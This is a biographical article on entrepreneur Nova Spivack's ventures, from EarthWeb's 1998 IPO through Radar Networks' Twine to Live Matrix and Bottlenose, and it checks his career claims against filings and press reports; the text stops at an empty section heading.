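# Nova Spivack's career: EarthWeb, Radar Networks and later AI ventures

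## Early computing work and the founding of EarthWeb

Nova Spivack is an American entrepreneur who has co-founded internet and AI companies since 1994, beginning with EarthWeb, an early web company in New York. He now runs Mindcorp, which sells AI research and analysis software to large corporations, and chairs the Arch Mission Foundation, a nonprofit that sends archives of human knowledge into space.

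Nova Spivack's first jobs were in AI and supercomputing. The main source for them is the *Biography* on his own website. He writes that during high school and college he worked at Kurzweil, which made a reading machine for blind people, and at Thinking Machines, which made a supercomputer that split a calculation across thousands of processors. At Kurzweil he worked on neural networks for recognising printed characters. At Thinking Machines he joined physics projects, co-wrote a manual on parallel Fortran (a language for scientific programming) and helped build an internal hypertext network for the company's researchers.

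The second of these jobs overlapped with Spivack's degree at Oberlin College in Ohio. Bijal Trivedi writes in *Manhattan via Nepal* (1998), a profile for the college's alumni magazine, that in his junior year he worked 40 hours a week for Thinking Machines, skipped most of his classes, and then took a semester off to recover. He gave up computer science two courses short of a major and graduated in philosophy in 1991, concentrating on the philosophy of mind. "I never wanted to be a programmer," he told her. In 1992 he attended the International Space University, a graduate programme for the space industry. He calls the qualification a professional degree in one part of his biography and a certificate in another. He later worked in Japan on a design for a solar power satellite.

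After a year of travel in Asia, Spivack took a job in Massachusetts that led directly to EarthWeb. His employer, Individual Inc., produced personalised news digests for large corporations, using software that sorted incoming stories by each subscriber's interests. He edited the internet and multimedia news for about eight months, testing the filters late into the night and reading hundreds of press releases. He told Trivedi that the work gave him a "massive brain dump" about the internet industry as it was forming. EarthWeb's *Schedule 14A*, the statement it sent shareholders before their 1999 annual meeting, lists his title at Individual as "Editor/Reviewer", while his current biography calls him a "trend detection analyst". The newer title was probably influenced by his later company Bottlenose, which sold trend detection, the automatic spotting of topics whose volume or spread in a stream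 of messages is changing unusually.

### From charity sites to paying clients

Spivack met Jack Hidary at a vegan sushi party in Manhattan in mid-February 1994, and the two talked for six hours. Hidary held a neuroscience fellowship at the National Institutes of Health and had helped build Columbia University's online campus service. Both wanted to start an internet company. Hidary's younger brother Murray, who had studied music and composition at New York University, became the third founder. The three founders lived in Boston, Washington and New York, and had no office or clients.

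The first project, ReliefNet, was Jack Hidary's idea. During that year's humanitarian crisis in Rwanda, he looked for information on relief efforts, found none, and suggested putting the relief agencies online. The ReliefNet website had information about the major charities, news reports from Rwanda and an encrypted form for donations, which Trivedi calls the first system for giving to charity online. According to Trivedi, Spivack designed the site, wrote software and coordinated freelance web developers in Boston. Jack Hidary handled the hardware and the network connection, and the two brothers persuaded the charities to take part.

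ReliefRock for Rwanda came next, and both Trivedi and Spivack describe it as the first online benefit concert. "Concert" is a loose description, since visitors listened to music samples donated by Warner Bros. Records and pledged money in return. The founders adapted this arrangement from the Internet Underground Music Archive, a site that offered clips from forthcoming albums.

Neither project was a business, but they attracted companies that wanted their own websites, and EarthWeb started building them for a fee. Its breakthrough client was the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which at first turned the founders down. They spent a weekend on the museum's steps asking visitors whether they would like a website, then pestered its information officer for six months. Microsoft, America Online, CompuServe and IBM also wanted the job, and by Spivack's account some of them offered to do it for free.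 The museum still paid EarthWeb, though "not a lot". Commissions from the New York Stock Exchange and the telephone company US West followed, and within a year EarthWeb had a staff of 20 and a small office on Park Avenue.

Spivack also co-wrote patents for HyperTV, a product owned by the interactive television company ACTV. He dates the patents to the mid-1990s. In his description, a broadcaster would place web addresses in the vertical blanking interval, the short gap between pictures in an analogue television signal. A suitably equipped television or computer would read each address and open the web page beside the live programme. He writes that Disney later bought the patents.

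### Java and a better multiple

Website building soon filled up with competitors. The founders also wanted to take the company public, and investors did not value consultancies highly. Spivack told Trivedi that a consulting firm typically fetched two to three times its annual revenue, while a media or technology firm could fetch 30 to 60 times. So EarthWeb, in his words, "transformed itself into a technology firm".

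In 1995, Sun Microsystems released Java, a programming language suited to the internet. Spivack came up with Gamelan, an online directory of Java resources for programmers, and named it after the orchestras of the island of Java because "all the good coffee names were gone". Sun endorsed it as the exclusive official directory for the language. EarthWeb then expanded its coverage to all computer technologies and made Gamelan part of a larger site, developer.com, with news, job listings, discussion forums, technical help, a software store and a free library of more than a hundred reference texts. Most of the site was free to programmers, and advertisers paid to reach them.

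The change took longer than the profile suggests. According to EarthWeb's *Form 10-K* (1999), its annual report for 1998, the company mainly built and maintained other people's sites until mid-1997. It then closed that business. EarthWeb's *Prospectus* of May 1999 shows revenue from the online services rising from $472,000 in 1996 to $1.1 million in 1997 and $3.3 million in 1998. Net losses also rose, from $2.0 million to $7.8 million and then $9.0 million. The investment firm Warburg Pincus funded much of these losses, paying about $6.7 million for shares in October 1996 and another $10 million in June 1997.

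### The offering of 11 November 1998

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the public. An investment bank, the underwriter, sets a price and sells the new shares to clients it chooses just before trading opens on a stock exchange. Everyone else has to buy on the open market, at whatever price those clients will accept. The Los Angeles Times explained in *Theglobe.com Sets Record for 1st-Day Trading* (1998) that underwriters almost always set the price low on purpose so that the shares rise. A company selling its own shares receives the offer price, less fees, so any first-day gain goes to the investors who bought at that price.

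EarthWeb sold 2.1 million shares at $14 through J.P. Morgan, raising $29.4 million before fees. The shares opened at $41, reached $59 and closed at $48.69, 248% above the offering price. At that price, the first buyers had a combined paper profit of nearly $73 million. InternetNews reported in *Investors Appear to Love Internet IPOs Again* that 11.4 million shares traded that day. The 2.1 million shares on sale therefore changed hands more than five times on average, so few of the first buyers can have held theirs for long.

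EarthWeb had revenue of $1.9 million in the first nine months of 1998, or about $2.5 million a year, and lost $5.3 million over the same nine months. CNNfn's *IPOs make stellar comeback* (1998) gave a market value of $106 million, which fits the $14 offer price and is roughly 42 times annual revenue, within the range of multiples Spivack had described. By the close of the first day, the multiple was about 154, according to InternetNews's figures. The change of business had therefore raised the valuation before public trading began, and the further rise came from investors' enthusiasm. Paul Bard, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told CNNfn that day that the shares were "certainly overvalued". They went as high as $85.06 that Friday and ended the year at $38.88, below their first-day close but still nearly three times the offer price.

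EarthWeb's first-day gain fell just short of the Nasdaq record for an IPO. Spivack calls the offering "record-breaking" in his biography, and *Nova Spivack*, a speaker profile from about 2009, wrongly credits EarthWeb with Nasdaq's largest one-day percentage gain for an IPO up to that point. The Los Angeles Times, in *IPOs Sparking Interest Again* (1998), ranked EarthWeb second to the internet broadcaster Broadcast.com, which had also listed on Nasdaq and had risen from $18 to $62.75 on 17 July. Broadcast.com gained 248.6% and EarthWeb 247.8%. The day after the offering, CBS News correctly described EarthWeb's gain as "just short of a record-setting premium" in *EarthWeb Shares Soar Again*. A day later, theGlobe.com, which helped people set up web pages, rose 606% and passed them both.

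Spivack may not have started the exaggeration. On the afternoon of the IPO, CNNfn reported that the shares were up "more than 300 percent" at $47.50, but the gain at that price was 239%. By January 2000, The Wall Street Transcript was using "record-breaking" in a profile of Jack Hidary.

The 2009 profile also credits EarthWeb with setting off a wave of technology IPOs, a claim that has more support. No internet company had gone public for about two months, and reporters at the time treated EarthWeb's debut as the reopening of the IPO market. But theGlobe.com had filed in July and was already due to price its shares that week, and analysts told CNNfn that eBay's soaring stock had restored investors' confidence.

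### Leaving EarthWeb, and the question of Dice

Spivack was no longer an executive at EarthWeb when it went public. The 1999 *Schedule 14A* lists him as executive vice president for strategic planning from April 1996 until July 1998. On 1 August 1998, more than three months before the IPO, he became a paid adviser to the chief executive on an 18-month contract at $6,000 a month. The contract barred him from competing with EarthWeb during its term and for two years afterwards. Jack Hidary was president and chief executive throughout, and Murray Hidary ran business development and served as treasurer. In March 1999 each Hidary brother held about 12% of the shares and Spivack held 6.16%.

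He stayed on the board a little longer. In April 1999 the other directors nominated him for another three-year term, to be voted on on 20 May, and he was still listed as a director on 7 May. EarthWeb's *Prospectus* of August 1999 shows that he had left by 30 June. Peter Derow, a former president of Newsweek, had joined in May for the term Spivack would have served, which ran to 2002. The filings give no reason for either departure. The closest to an explanation is Spivack's remark to Trivedi in early 1998 that he did not expect to stay more than another five years and hoped to return to studying Buddhism in Asia. In the 2009 profile he goes straight on to advising and investing in start-ups.

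The filings also show that he sold 4,713 shares back to the company in December 1998 for about $200,000, and another 10,000 in a public offering at $37 a share the following May. That left him 513,809 shares, worth about $19 million at the August 1999 price. He must have sold some of these by March 2000, because together they would have been just over 5% of the company, and EarthWeb's 2000 *Schedule 14A* does not list him among the holders of more than 5%.

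In December 2000, EarthWeb sold most of its content sites, including developer.com, to the publisher internet.com. It kept Dice, a job board for technology workers, and took its name. Dice went through a bankruptcy reorganisation in 2003, new owners bought it in 2005 for about $200 million, and it went public again in 2007.

In his biography, Spivack counts Dice's 2007 offering as "a second IPO of spinout, DICE". Dice did not spin out of EarthWeb. Lloyd Linn co-founded it in 1990, four years before EarthWeb existed, and EarthWeb bought it in February 1999. Adding Dice to EarthWeb's 1998 accounts raises revenue from $3.3 million to $11.1 million, so Dice's revenue was more than twice its buyer's. Spivack was one of EarthWeb's five directors at the time of the purchase and left the board within about five months. The offering came eight years later, after a bankruptcy and a change of owners.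 He can fairly claim little more than having co-founded the company that bought Dice.

### nVention and Siri

In 1999 and 2000 Spivack worked with SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, and its subsidiary Sarnoff on a new technology incubator called nVention. Such incubators turn laboratory ideas into companies that outside investors will fund. Kathleen McGinn Spring reported in *Sarnoff For-Profit Gets State Funds* (2001) that nVention had won $500,000 from the state of New Jersey and was looking for ventures in "digital convergence" with a $1 billion market. According to the 2009 profile, Spivack "helped to co-found" nVention.

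Spivack goes further in his current biography, where he lists "SRI's venture incubator that launched Siri" among the ventures he helped build. Apple bought Siri, a voice assistant, in 2010. In a shorter version on the same site, Spivack writes that the incubator "spun out dozens of ventures, including Siri".

*The development of Siri and the SRI Venture Creation Process*, a detailed account from SRI by Norman Winarsky, Bill Mark and Henry Kressel, traces the business idea for Siri to Vanguard, a project that Winarsky and Mark began in 2002, betting that people would talk to their phones. In 2003 SRI took the lead on CALO, a research programme on software assistants that the US Defense Department's research agency funded with more than $150 million. Adam Cheyer, who had worked on both projects, started building Siri's core software in 2006. Dag Kittlaus arrived from Motorola in 2007 to help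 lead the venture, and SRI spun it out in January 2008. The paper does not mention Spivack in its account of these years. The omission is somewhat significant because Kressel, a Warburg Pincus partner, knew him from serving together on EarthWeb's board.

nVention's connection to Siri is institutional, as the name survived at SRI. Winarsky and colleagues list an "nVention Forum" among the steps a proposed company went through before leaving the institute, and an SXSW speaker page lists Winarsky as chair of an nVention Board that worked with venture capitalists and as a founder of SRI's venture process. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Norman Winarsky*, he dates his presidency of SRI Ventures from 2001, after Spivack's founding work. Spivack has a stronger connection to Siri through CALO, which Winarsky and colleagues call "a major inspiration" for Siri. His next company, Radar Networks, licensed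 technology to CALO.

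## Radar Networks and Twine: organising information by its meaning

Spivack founded Radar Networks in San Francisco in 2003 with Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher. They wanted to build consumer products on the Semantic Web, a set of World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards for publishing data so that software can process the data's meaning as well as display it.

### From a web page to triples

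An ordinary link takes a reader from one page to another, but software cannot tell why the two are connected. On the Semantic Web, every link has a type. Suppose someone saves a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Software could record it as three statements:

- this page | is about | Ada Lovelace
- Ada Lovelace | is a | mathematician
- Ada Lovelace | worked with | Charles Babbage

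Each statement is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A triple store is a database built to hold and query triples.

Suppose someone else saves a museum's video of the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, with a caption that names neither Lovelace nor Babbage. If the store already holds the triple "Charles Babbage | designed | the Difference Engine", perhaps from a third item, software can follow the links from the biography to Lovelace, then to Babbage, the machine and the video. A keyword search would miss the connection because the biography and the caption share no keywords.

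An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things a system can describe and the relations that can hold between them. Here it might include the rule that every mathematician is a person. A search for people would then find Lovelace, although she isn't labelled a person in any triple. The W3C's format for triples is RDF, its language for ontologies is OWL, and its query language is SPARQL.

Spivack argued that all this would make software cheaper to write. At an April 2008 conference covered in The Next Web's *Nova Spivack* (2008), he proposed moving "intelligence out of applications, into the data". Developers would no longer have to program each application with its own knowledge of recipes or companies, because applications could draw on facts and rules that others had published. He guessed that the Semantic Web would become mainstream around 2010, though he conceded that the tools for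 start-ups were not ready yet.

### CALO and the funding rounds

Thórisson was Radar's chief technology officer until 2004, when he joined Reykjavik University. Evri's 2010 press release about buying Radar named only Spivack as the founder. Jim Wissner, who joined soon after the founding, became chief architect.

Before Twine, Radar worked on CALO, SRI's research programme on software assistants. *Case Study* (Wissner and Spivack, 2009), a description of Twine for the W3C, mentions this work only briefly. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Nova Spivack*, Radar developed technologies based on Semantic Web standards and licensed them to the project. In his biography, Spivack claims "a role" on CALO and places it during his work with SRI's incubator. The encyclopedia entry says he was still consulting to the incubator when he founded Radar in 2003, the year SRI took on CALO, so his role may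 have come through either the incubator or Radar.

Radar had no venture capital for its first three years. Spivack told VentureBeat in 2007 that plenty of venture capitalists had called him insane, and that he hoped to publish a list of the rejections one day. The first round, in April 2006, raised $5 million from investors including Vulcan Capital, the investment firm of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Velocity Interactive Group led a second round of $13 million in February 2008, with Vulcan and Draper Fisher Jurvetson also investing.

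Those two rounds add up to the $18 million total in SiliconTap's *Radar Networks Raises $13M in Series B Funds*. By the time of the sale in 2010, Digital Media Wire was reporting "at least $24 million". The difference is probably debt, since ONE's *Radar Networks*, an entry in a Spanish government database of start-ups, lists two debt financings of $3 million each alongside the two share sales, for a total of exactly $24 million. Kando, another company database, lists a venture-debt firm, Western Technology Investment, among Radar's backers. VentureBeat seems to credit Vulcan with the whole $18 million, which cannot be right because other investors contributed.

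### How Twine worked

Radar announced Twine on 19 October 2007 and began admitting invited testers. The press got access in March 2008, and the site opened to everyone on 21 October 2008. Spivack intended Twine to be the first consumer application of the Semantic Web, but MIT Technology Review's *The Semantic Web Goes Mainstream* (2007) called it "one of the first commercial applications" of Semantic Web standards. Spivack's current biography also uses the phrase "one of the first".

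Spivack told LinuxInsider that people could add information to Twine by emailing it, bookmarking it, importing it automatically from other places, writing notes or filling out data forms. The material could be a web page, a video, a Word file or a string of emails.

Twine then analysed the text, picked out people, places and organisations, generated a summary and added tags. The language processing came from Cogito, a product that Expert System (2008) described as "embedded in Twine". VentureBeat's *Early Twine review* (2008) credited Radar with developing the semantic technology in-house, which was true of the triple store and the platform above it but not of the language processing.

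Each tag led to a page for the person or thing it named, so two items about the same person could link to the same page. Nicholas Carr, who saw a demonstration before the launch, wrote on his blog Rough Type that Radar had seeded Twine's database with material mined from the text, links and tags of other websites. As people added items, Twine built a record of their interests and recommended more items.

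Users organised what they saved into "twines", collections on a topic that could be private, shared within a group or public. Members contributed items and could act as moderators, and anyone following a public twine received what the others had found. The most popular, called "Cool", had thousands of members, but Wissner and Spivack were more interested in small ones, such as a group for enthusiasts of British cartoonists. "Human intelligence still trumps artificial intelligence today", they wrote, so they relied on people to choose the material and used software to add context to those choices.

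Radar also used the ontology to run the site. The ontology defined user accounts, permissions, friendships and parts of the screen, as well as the people and places in users' bookmarks. For example, a triple might record that a user belonged to a private twine, and a rule might let members read its contents. Developers could therefore add a new type of content or relationship while the site was running, without redesigning the database. Twine applied the ontology's rules only when a query came in, so many changes to the rules did not require rewriting stored data.

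This flexibility made the site harder to scale. A conventional database might keep a film's title, director and year in one row, but a triple store spreads them over several rows of a table, and a query with several conditions has to match that table against itself repeatedly. According to Wissner and Spivack, such tables could run to billions of rows. Radar added separate tables for some common types of data and planned a faster, cloud-based version for the third quarter of 2009.

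### Reviews and traffic

Early users had more trouble with the tags and with the idea of the product. After a few hours with the test version, Kathuria (2008) reported in *Social + Semantic = Twine* that the rate of false tags seemed "pretty high". For example, Twine had taken "New Oxford" from "New Oxford American Dictionary" and made it a separate tag. Carr had worried about this kind of error in October, writing that "There's nothing more irritating than a dopey artificial intelligence." Tagging errors did more damage in Twine than on an ordinary bookmarking site because the tags also linked items to each other.

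Radar knew that people struggled to understand what Twine was for. According to UXPA's *What's News*, the company tested it on fifteen users in late 2007 and found that the jargon put them off, even in San Francisco, so it cut back on terms like "Web 3.0" and "semantic web". In March 2008 more than 30,000 people were waiting to get in, but Jinfo's *Twine and information design* (2008) found that Twine's website still left a new visitor "somewhat puzzled about what it is". On the day of the public launch, Technologizer's *Twine* (2008) judged it much more powerful than Delicious, the leading bookmarking site, but "kind of frustrating".

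Traffic nevertheless grew. For March 2009, Wissner and Spivack reported nearly 1 million visitors, 100,000 registered contributors and 4 million pages of contributed content, citing Twine's own data and the measurement firm Compete. Delicious had about 2 million visitors a month, according to an article from the technology site ReadWriteWeb reprinted by ProVideo Coalition, and Spivack expected Twine to match that within months.

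These figures are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. Spivack said that 40% of the traffic came from Google, so many visitors had probably followed a search result to a single page and had no particular interest in Twine. There were about ten visitors for every registered contributor. Wissner and Spivack also gave a growth rate of about 80% a month, which is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 visitors the company had claimed in December 2008. If the 700,000 was a monthly figure, growth over the next three months averaged about 13% a month.

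### T2, the version that never came out

In September 2009 Spivack previewed Twine 2.0, or T2, and promised to release it later that year. Twine organised what its users saved, while T2 would search the wider web. In New Tech Post's *Interview (Part 2): Nova Spivack On The Fragmentation Of The Semantic Web*, from August 2010, he explained that Radar was indexing web pages, extracting their meaning and building a "faceted" index, which lets people filter results by their properties, such as a recipe's ingredients or cooking time. T2 would combine this index with users' stated likes and communities so that users could build search engines together.

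In *T2*, the search specialist Daniel Tunkelang (2009) liked the ambition but doubted the demonstration because it covered only recipes and restaurants. Information on both was already highly structured, and sites like Food Network and Yelp handled it well. He wanted to try T2 on other subjects before believing in it. He also noted that Microsoft's Bing and the open database Freebase were pursuing the same goal, and said he had tried the original Twine and "never understood it".

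Earlier in 2009, Radar was planning a service that would let outsiders write and host ontologies, which could have extended its software to subjects its own staff had not modelled. Neither this service nor T2 reached the public before the sale. Spivack (2010), *Twine "T2"*, a set of screenshots on his blog, shows T2 as still an internal test version.

### The sale to Evri

On 11 March 2010, Evri, a Seattle search start-up, announced that it had bought Radar Networks. Spivack told VentureBeat that Radar had failed to raise money and needed "a good home". He said several buyers were interested and that Evri made "the most compelling offer".

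The companies did not disclose the price, so there is no way to check how compelling it was. Vulcan Capital had invested in both companies. Gregory Huang reported in *Evri Acquires Radar Networks, Redesigns Semantic Search Website*, an article for the business news site Xconomy, that Vulcan had incubated Evri in 2007. The deal combined two of Vulcan's struggling investments in the same field, and it would have made sense for Vulcan at a low price.

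About ten people joined Evri from Twine, making a combined staff of just over 30, according to Xconomy's *How Semantic and Social Search Are Evolving*. Radar alone had employed 30 in October 2007. Evri also gained patents on language processing. Spivack became an adviser and soon turned to live data, the basis of his next companies, Live Matrix and Bottlenose. The press release, GrowthPoint's *Evri Announces Acquisition of Twine, Relaunches Consumer Site*, lists Dice.com among the companies he co-founded, an early version of the overstated claim in his current biography.

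Evri closed Twine on 14 May 2010 and let users download their links and comments. In Xconomy's *Evri Absorbs Twine, Goes Mobile for Tech News on Android Phones*, Evri's chief executive, Will Hunsinger, put Twine's audience at "hundreds of thousands" of visitors a month, which suggests it had shrunk since spring 2009. He had promised in March to build T2 into Evri, but by May he was talking about mobile news apps.

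Evri lasted until October 2012. GeekWire's *Paul Allen backed Evri calls it quits* reported that the company had cut staff and ended its commercial operations, keeping only some research and development on its patented technology.

### Why Twine failed

Spivack has given two rather different accounts of Radar Networks. In March 2010, shortly after the sale, he published a blog post on the lessons he had learned. As Huang summarised it, he advised founders to raise less venture capital, spend less, become profitable quickly and not stay on as long-term chief executive, all of which were choices within the company's control. In the New Tech Post interview that August, he emphasised two outside forces, the recession and technology that was not ready. He said T2 would have been "a candidate for a killer app" had "we been allowed to finish it".

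The recession hurt Radar. Twine opened to the public five weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the company needed another round of funding in the worst market for start-ups in years. But Vulcan, which Xconomy described as "doubling down" on Evri, still had money for semantic search. Investors were also backing Topsy, a Twitter search engine whose traffic was growing quickly. A company with strong growth or revenue might have found money even then, but Radar had neither a proven audience nor, it seems, much income. When Carr saw the product in 2007, Radar planned to begin with Google's standard advertisements and later add personalised ads, a paid version for professionals and fees for heavy use of the data.

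The complaint about triple stores has better support, because Wissner and Spivack had described the problem in 2009, when they had good reason to present Twine well. Spivack told New Tech Post that loading data could take a week, when most real applications needed to do it every hour. This would have been a serious obstacle for T2, which had to index much of the web, and may explain why it was late. It is a weaker explanation for the problems of the original Twine, which handled nearly a million visitors a month. Early reviewers complained mainly about bad tags and a confusing purpose, which a faster database would not have fixed.

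Spivack also blamed the standards themselves, which he called "technically difficult to understand and use" for mainstream developers. In 2009 he and Wissner had praised OWL for speeding up development and for being easier for non-technical experts to follow. The two views are compatible, since describing a subject is easier than building a fast application on the description. But few outside developers had a chance to work with Twine's data, because Radar's promise at the 2007 launch to open it through SPARQL was still only a plan in April 2009. The difficulty of the standards probably held back the Semantic Web as a whole more than Twine directly, and with it the supply of outside data that Spivack had counted on.

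Weak demand best explains Radar's failure, and Spivack left it out of the August interview. Tunkelang and the technology site TechCrunch had both noted the lack of broad adoption six months before the sale, while Radar was still working on T2. Evri's later history also suggests that another funding round would not have saved Radar. Evri had Allen's money, Radar's patents and some of Radar's engineers, but it still gave up its consumer business two and a half years after the sale. T2 was a different product and might have done better, but it would have had to compete with Google. In November 2009, Brian Bershad, who ran Google's Seattle engineering office, had publicly advised small companies to stay out of text search altogether.

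## Live Matrix, Bottlenose and other ventures built on live data

After Twine, which stored what people had already found, Spivack's next companies dealt with information as it appeared, such as a broadcast about to start online or a message sent a moment ago. In *The Problem with Stream 3.0*, Spivack writes that he turned to this subject after the sale of Twine. But ten months before the sale, in *Is The Stream What Comes After the Web?* (2009), he was already asking whether "the Stream" would replace the Web as the main metaphor for the internet.

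Spivack called the combined flow of tweets, Facebook posts, emails, news feeds and workplace messages "the Stream". By late 2011 Twitter was carrying more than 250 million tweets a day, and soon afterwards Spivack counted about 13,000 messages a day coming through his own accounts. He expected that without better filters the networks would become unusable, readers would give up, people would then stop posting, advertisers would leave, and the Stream would end as "machines posting to machines". Users and advertisers did not leave in this way, probably in part because the networks filtered posts themselves. Facebook already ranked posts for each user, and Twitter began to do so in 2016.

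Spivack also changed how he started companies. In a blog post after he moved from San Francisco to Los Angeles, Spivack (2011) described himself as a "producer" of ventures, on the model of a film studio. A developer would first work on an idea unpaid. If the result was promising, Spivack paid a small sum to "option" it and get a prototype. He and other investors then put in money in stages. In most cases he took no more than an equal share with his co-founders, and he often left the chief executive's job to one of them. This was close to the advice he had given other founders after the sale of Radar Networks.

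### Live Matrix

Live Matrix was a guide, modelled on television listings, to anything online that had a start time. SiliconANGLE's *Live Matrix Brings a TV Guide to Current and Upcoming Web Event* (2010) gave as examples a video stream of an Apple press event and a Wednesday evening sale on the shopping site Gilt. Spivack co-founded Live Matrix with Sanjay Reddy, provided its first funding and sat on the board, while Reddy ran the company. Reddy came from Gemstar-TV Guide, where he had overseen the auction that led to that company's sale for $2.8 billion in 2008.

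The site opened in September 2010. According to a press release, TMCnet's *OVGuide Acquires Live Matrix, Sanjay Reddy Appointed CEO* (2012), it tracked over 4 million events across more than 400 "channels and indexes", with an average of 300,000 a week. The release does not explain how Live Matrix collected its listings, but software must have gathered most of them, because 300,000 a week is far too many for editors to enter by hand. At that rate, the site would have reached 4 million events in about 13 weeks, but it had been open for 17 months, so the weekly figure probably describes its size near the end of that period.

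OVGuide, a Los Angeles guide to online video with 12 million visitors a month, announced on 8 February 2012 that it had bought Live Matrix for an undisclosed amount of its own stock. With the purchase, Reddy became OVGuide's full-time chief executive, replacing Peter Lee, a partner at Baroda Ventures, which socalTECH's *OVGuide Buys Live Matrix* described as OVGuide's principal backer. The sellers received shares in a private company, so their return depended on how OVGuide fared. The internet television company FilmOn later bought OVGuide, according to Spivack's biography, which gives no price.

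At about the same time, Spivack launched StreamGlider, an iPad app that showed live feeds on a user's interests in one visual dashboard. He had co-founded the venture with Bill McDaniel and John Breslin, who both worked on semantic software. Spivack lists it as closed.

### Bottlenose, from Twitter reader to Nerve Center

Spivack founded Bottlenose in 2010 with Dominiek ter Heide, a web developer from Amsterdam who became its chief technology officer. Spivack supplied the first funding and, unlike at his other ventures of the time, worked there full-time as chief executive.

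The first version, a web dashboard for reading social media, opened to invited testers in December 2011. It analysed incoming messages and filtered them by the user's interests. Tweets contained very few words, and the founders patented language processing for what they called "micro content". People without an invitation code could get in with a high enough score from Klout, a company Spivack had invested in.

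By the public beta in 2012, Spivack was calling Bottlenose an "attention engine". It still filtered a user's own messages, but it now also showed what people were paying attention to, worldwide or in one place. Companies had more reason than individuals to pay for this new function. As an app built on Twitter's data, Bottlenose was also subject to Twitter's rules for outside developers, which Spivack had criticised in 2011. In the summer of 2013 Bottlenose raised $3.6 million from ff Venture Capital, Lerer Ventures and others. Daily Research News' *Social Media Analyst Bottlenose Gets $3.6m* (2013) reported that the money would pay for engineers and sales staff before the company entered the business market that autumn.

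Bottlenose released its business product, Nerve Center, in October 2013. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2013), Spivack said, "Today, businesses are blind to the present". Nerve Center ranked trends by their likely effect on a business and alerted marketers to those that concerned their brand. MarTech's *Bottlenose Launches "Nerve Center" An Enterprise Trend Intelligence & Discovery Tool* said it was meant to answer the question "Does this really matter?", so that a company could head off a damaging story or ignore a harmless one.

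### How trend detection works

A list of the most discussed topics is a poor way to detect trends because the same big names are always at the top. Software has to compare each topic's mentions with their usual level and then check how fast they are changing. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a drinks brand that normally gets about 200 mentions an hour, with most hours falling within 20 of that.

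| Time | Mentions in the hour | Above usual level | Change from previous hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00 | 260 | 60 | +60 |
| 13:00 | 340 | 140 | +80 |
| 14:00 | 500 | 300 | +160 |
| 15:00 | 510 | 310 | +10 |

At noon the brand is 60 mentions above its usual level, three times its normal variation, so the software flags it. For a brand with 10,000 mentions an hour, a rise of 60 would be negligible. By 14:00 the hourly increase has grown from 60 to 160, so growth is still speeding up. Someone watching only the total would see the highest count at 15:00, three hours after the flag, but by then the count has hardly moved for an hour and the surge is probably ending.

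Choosing how large a jump should trigger an alert is difficult. When a system follows thousands of topics, some will jump by chance every hour, so a low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one delays the alert until the trend is already widely known. Nerve Center 2.0, which Bottlenose released in June 2014, used machine learning to pick out "statistically significant trends as they occur", according to destinationCRM's *Bottlenose Debuts Nerve Center 2.0* (2014). The software also estimated the emotions and demographics behind a trend.

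### Broadcast data, KPMG and customers

In March 2014 Bottlenose added live television and radio data from the media monitoring company Critical Mention, so customers could follow a topic on air and on social media together. Bottlenose also patented a tool for showing correlations between data streams, which Spivack, ter Heide and Mousavi (2014) described in *System and method for revealing correlations between data streams*. It might show, for example, that Twitter mentions of a product tended to rise soon after television mentions, though this alone would not prove that the broadcasts caused the tweets.

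Spivack had grand hopes for this work, which his biography traces to psychohistory, the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that predicts the behaviour of whole societies. Bottlenose promised in its publicity to map "the evolving global mind". ArnoldIT's *Bottlenose* (2014), a sceptical comment on the company, took this to mean that a commercial firm would deliver "all" information to its customers, and compared one of the company's diagrams to the output of specialised police and intelligence systems.

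Spivack wrote that Nerve Center 2.0 analysed 72 billion messages a day, nearly 300 times the daily number of tweets he had given for late 2011. Twitter had grown far less than that, so the total cannot refer to separate tweets. It may include machine-generated data, or count a message again each time the software analysed it. The total also does not show how many of the alerts were useful.

Daily Research News' *KPMG Buys Stake in Trend Intelligence Firm Bottlenose* (2014) reported in December that the investment fund of KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, had bought a "substantial" stake. KPMG's member firms also took a licence to use Nerve Center with their own clients. In February 2015 Bottlenose confirmed a $13.4 million round led by KPMG's fund. That brought its total funding to about $20 million, slightly more than Radar Networks had raised by selling shares. Despite his advice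 to other founders, Spivack had again raised a lot of venture capital and was still chief executive in late 2016.

The vendor directory CabinetM lists four current or past Bottlenose customers: the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard, the digital agency Razorfish, the trade magazine Adweek and No Labels, a political nonprofit. No Labels used Bottlenose to study bipartisanship during the 2014 State of the Union address. Spivack's biography claims "50+ global brands, governments, advertising agencies", along with use at the Olympics. Both accounts may be right, because agencies and KPMG could have brought in many well-known brands as indirect users. KPMG was also a shareholder, so its licence is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected company would be.

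Bottlenose released the last major version of its software, Nerve Center 3.0, in September 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Bottlenose aims to automate business intelligence with AI* (2016) described it as a general tool for business decisions, including staffing and investments as well as advertising. Spivack argued that companies could not hire enough data scientists to keep up with their data and would have to "automate the analyst", an aim similar to that of his later AI company, Mindcorp.

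### How Bottlenose ended

Spivack's list of ventures marks Bottlenose as "Sold" but doesn't name the buyer. Patent records suggest it may have been Blazent. Bottlenose received a patent on analysing messages across networks in April 2017, and a further application with the same title was published in May, still under Bottlenose's name. Trea's *Dominiek ter Heide*, a patent listing for Spivack's co-founder, shows that Blazent owned a second patent with that title when it was granted in January 2018.

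Blazent made software for corporate IT departments. SiliconANGLE's *Blazent gives its IT insight platform a Big Data boost* (2015) reported that the software used more than 230 connectors to collect information about a company's computers and systems in one database. Bottlenose's technology for processing live data would have suited that business. Blazent is the most likely buyer of Bottlenose, but the record does not prove that it bought the whole company, because a company can sell its patents separately.

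Bottlenose probably sold for a modest price. Spivack's biography names the buyers of Radar Networks, Live Matrix and Klout but not the buyer of Bottlenose, the company he had spent the most time on. If he added the "Sold" label along with an update note dated 8 June 2017, the sale had happened by then. Ter Heide later worked on data systems at Litmus Health. Spivack set up Magical, a Los Angeles studio that started its own science and technology companies. He wrote in *Magical, My New Startup Studio in LA, Comes Out of Stealth* that it did not invest in outside ones.

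### The Daily Dot and Klout

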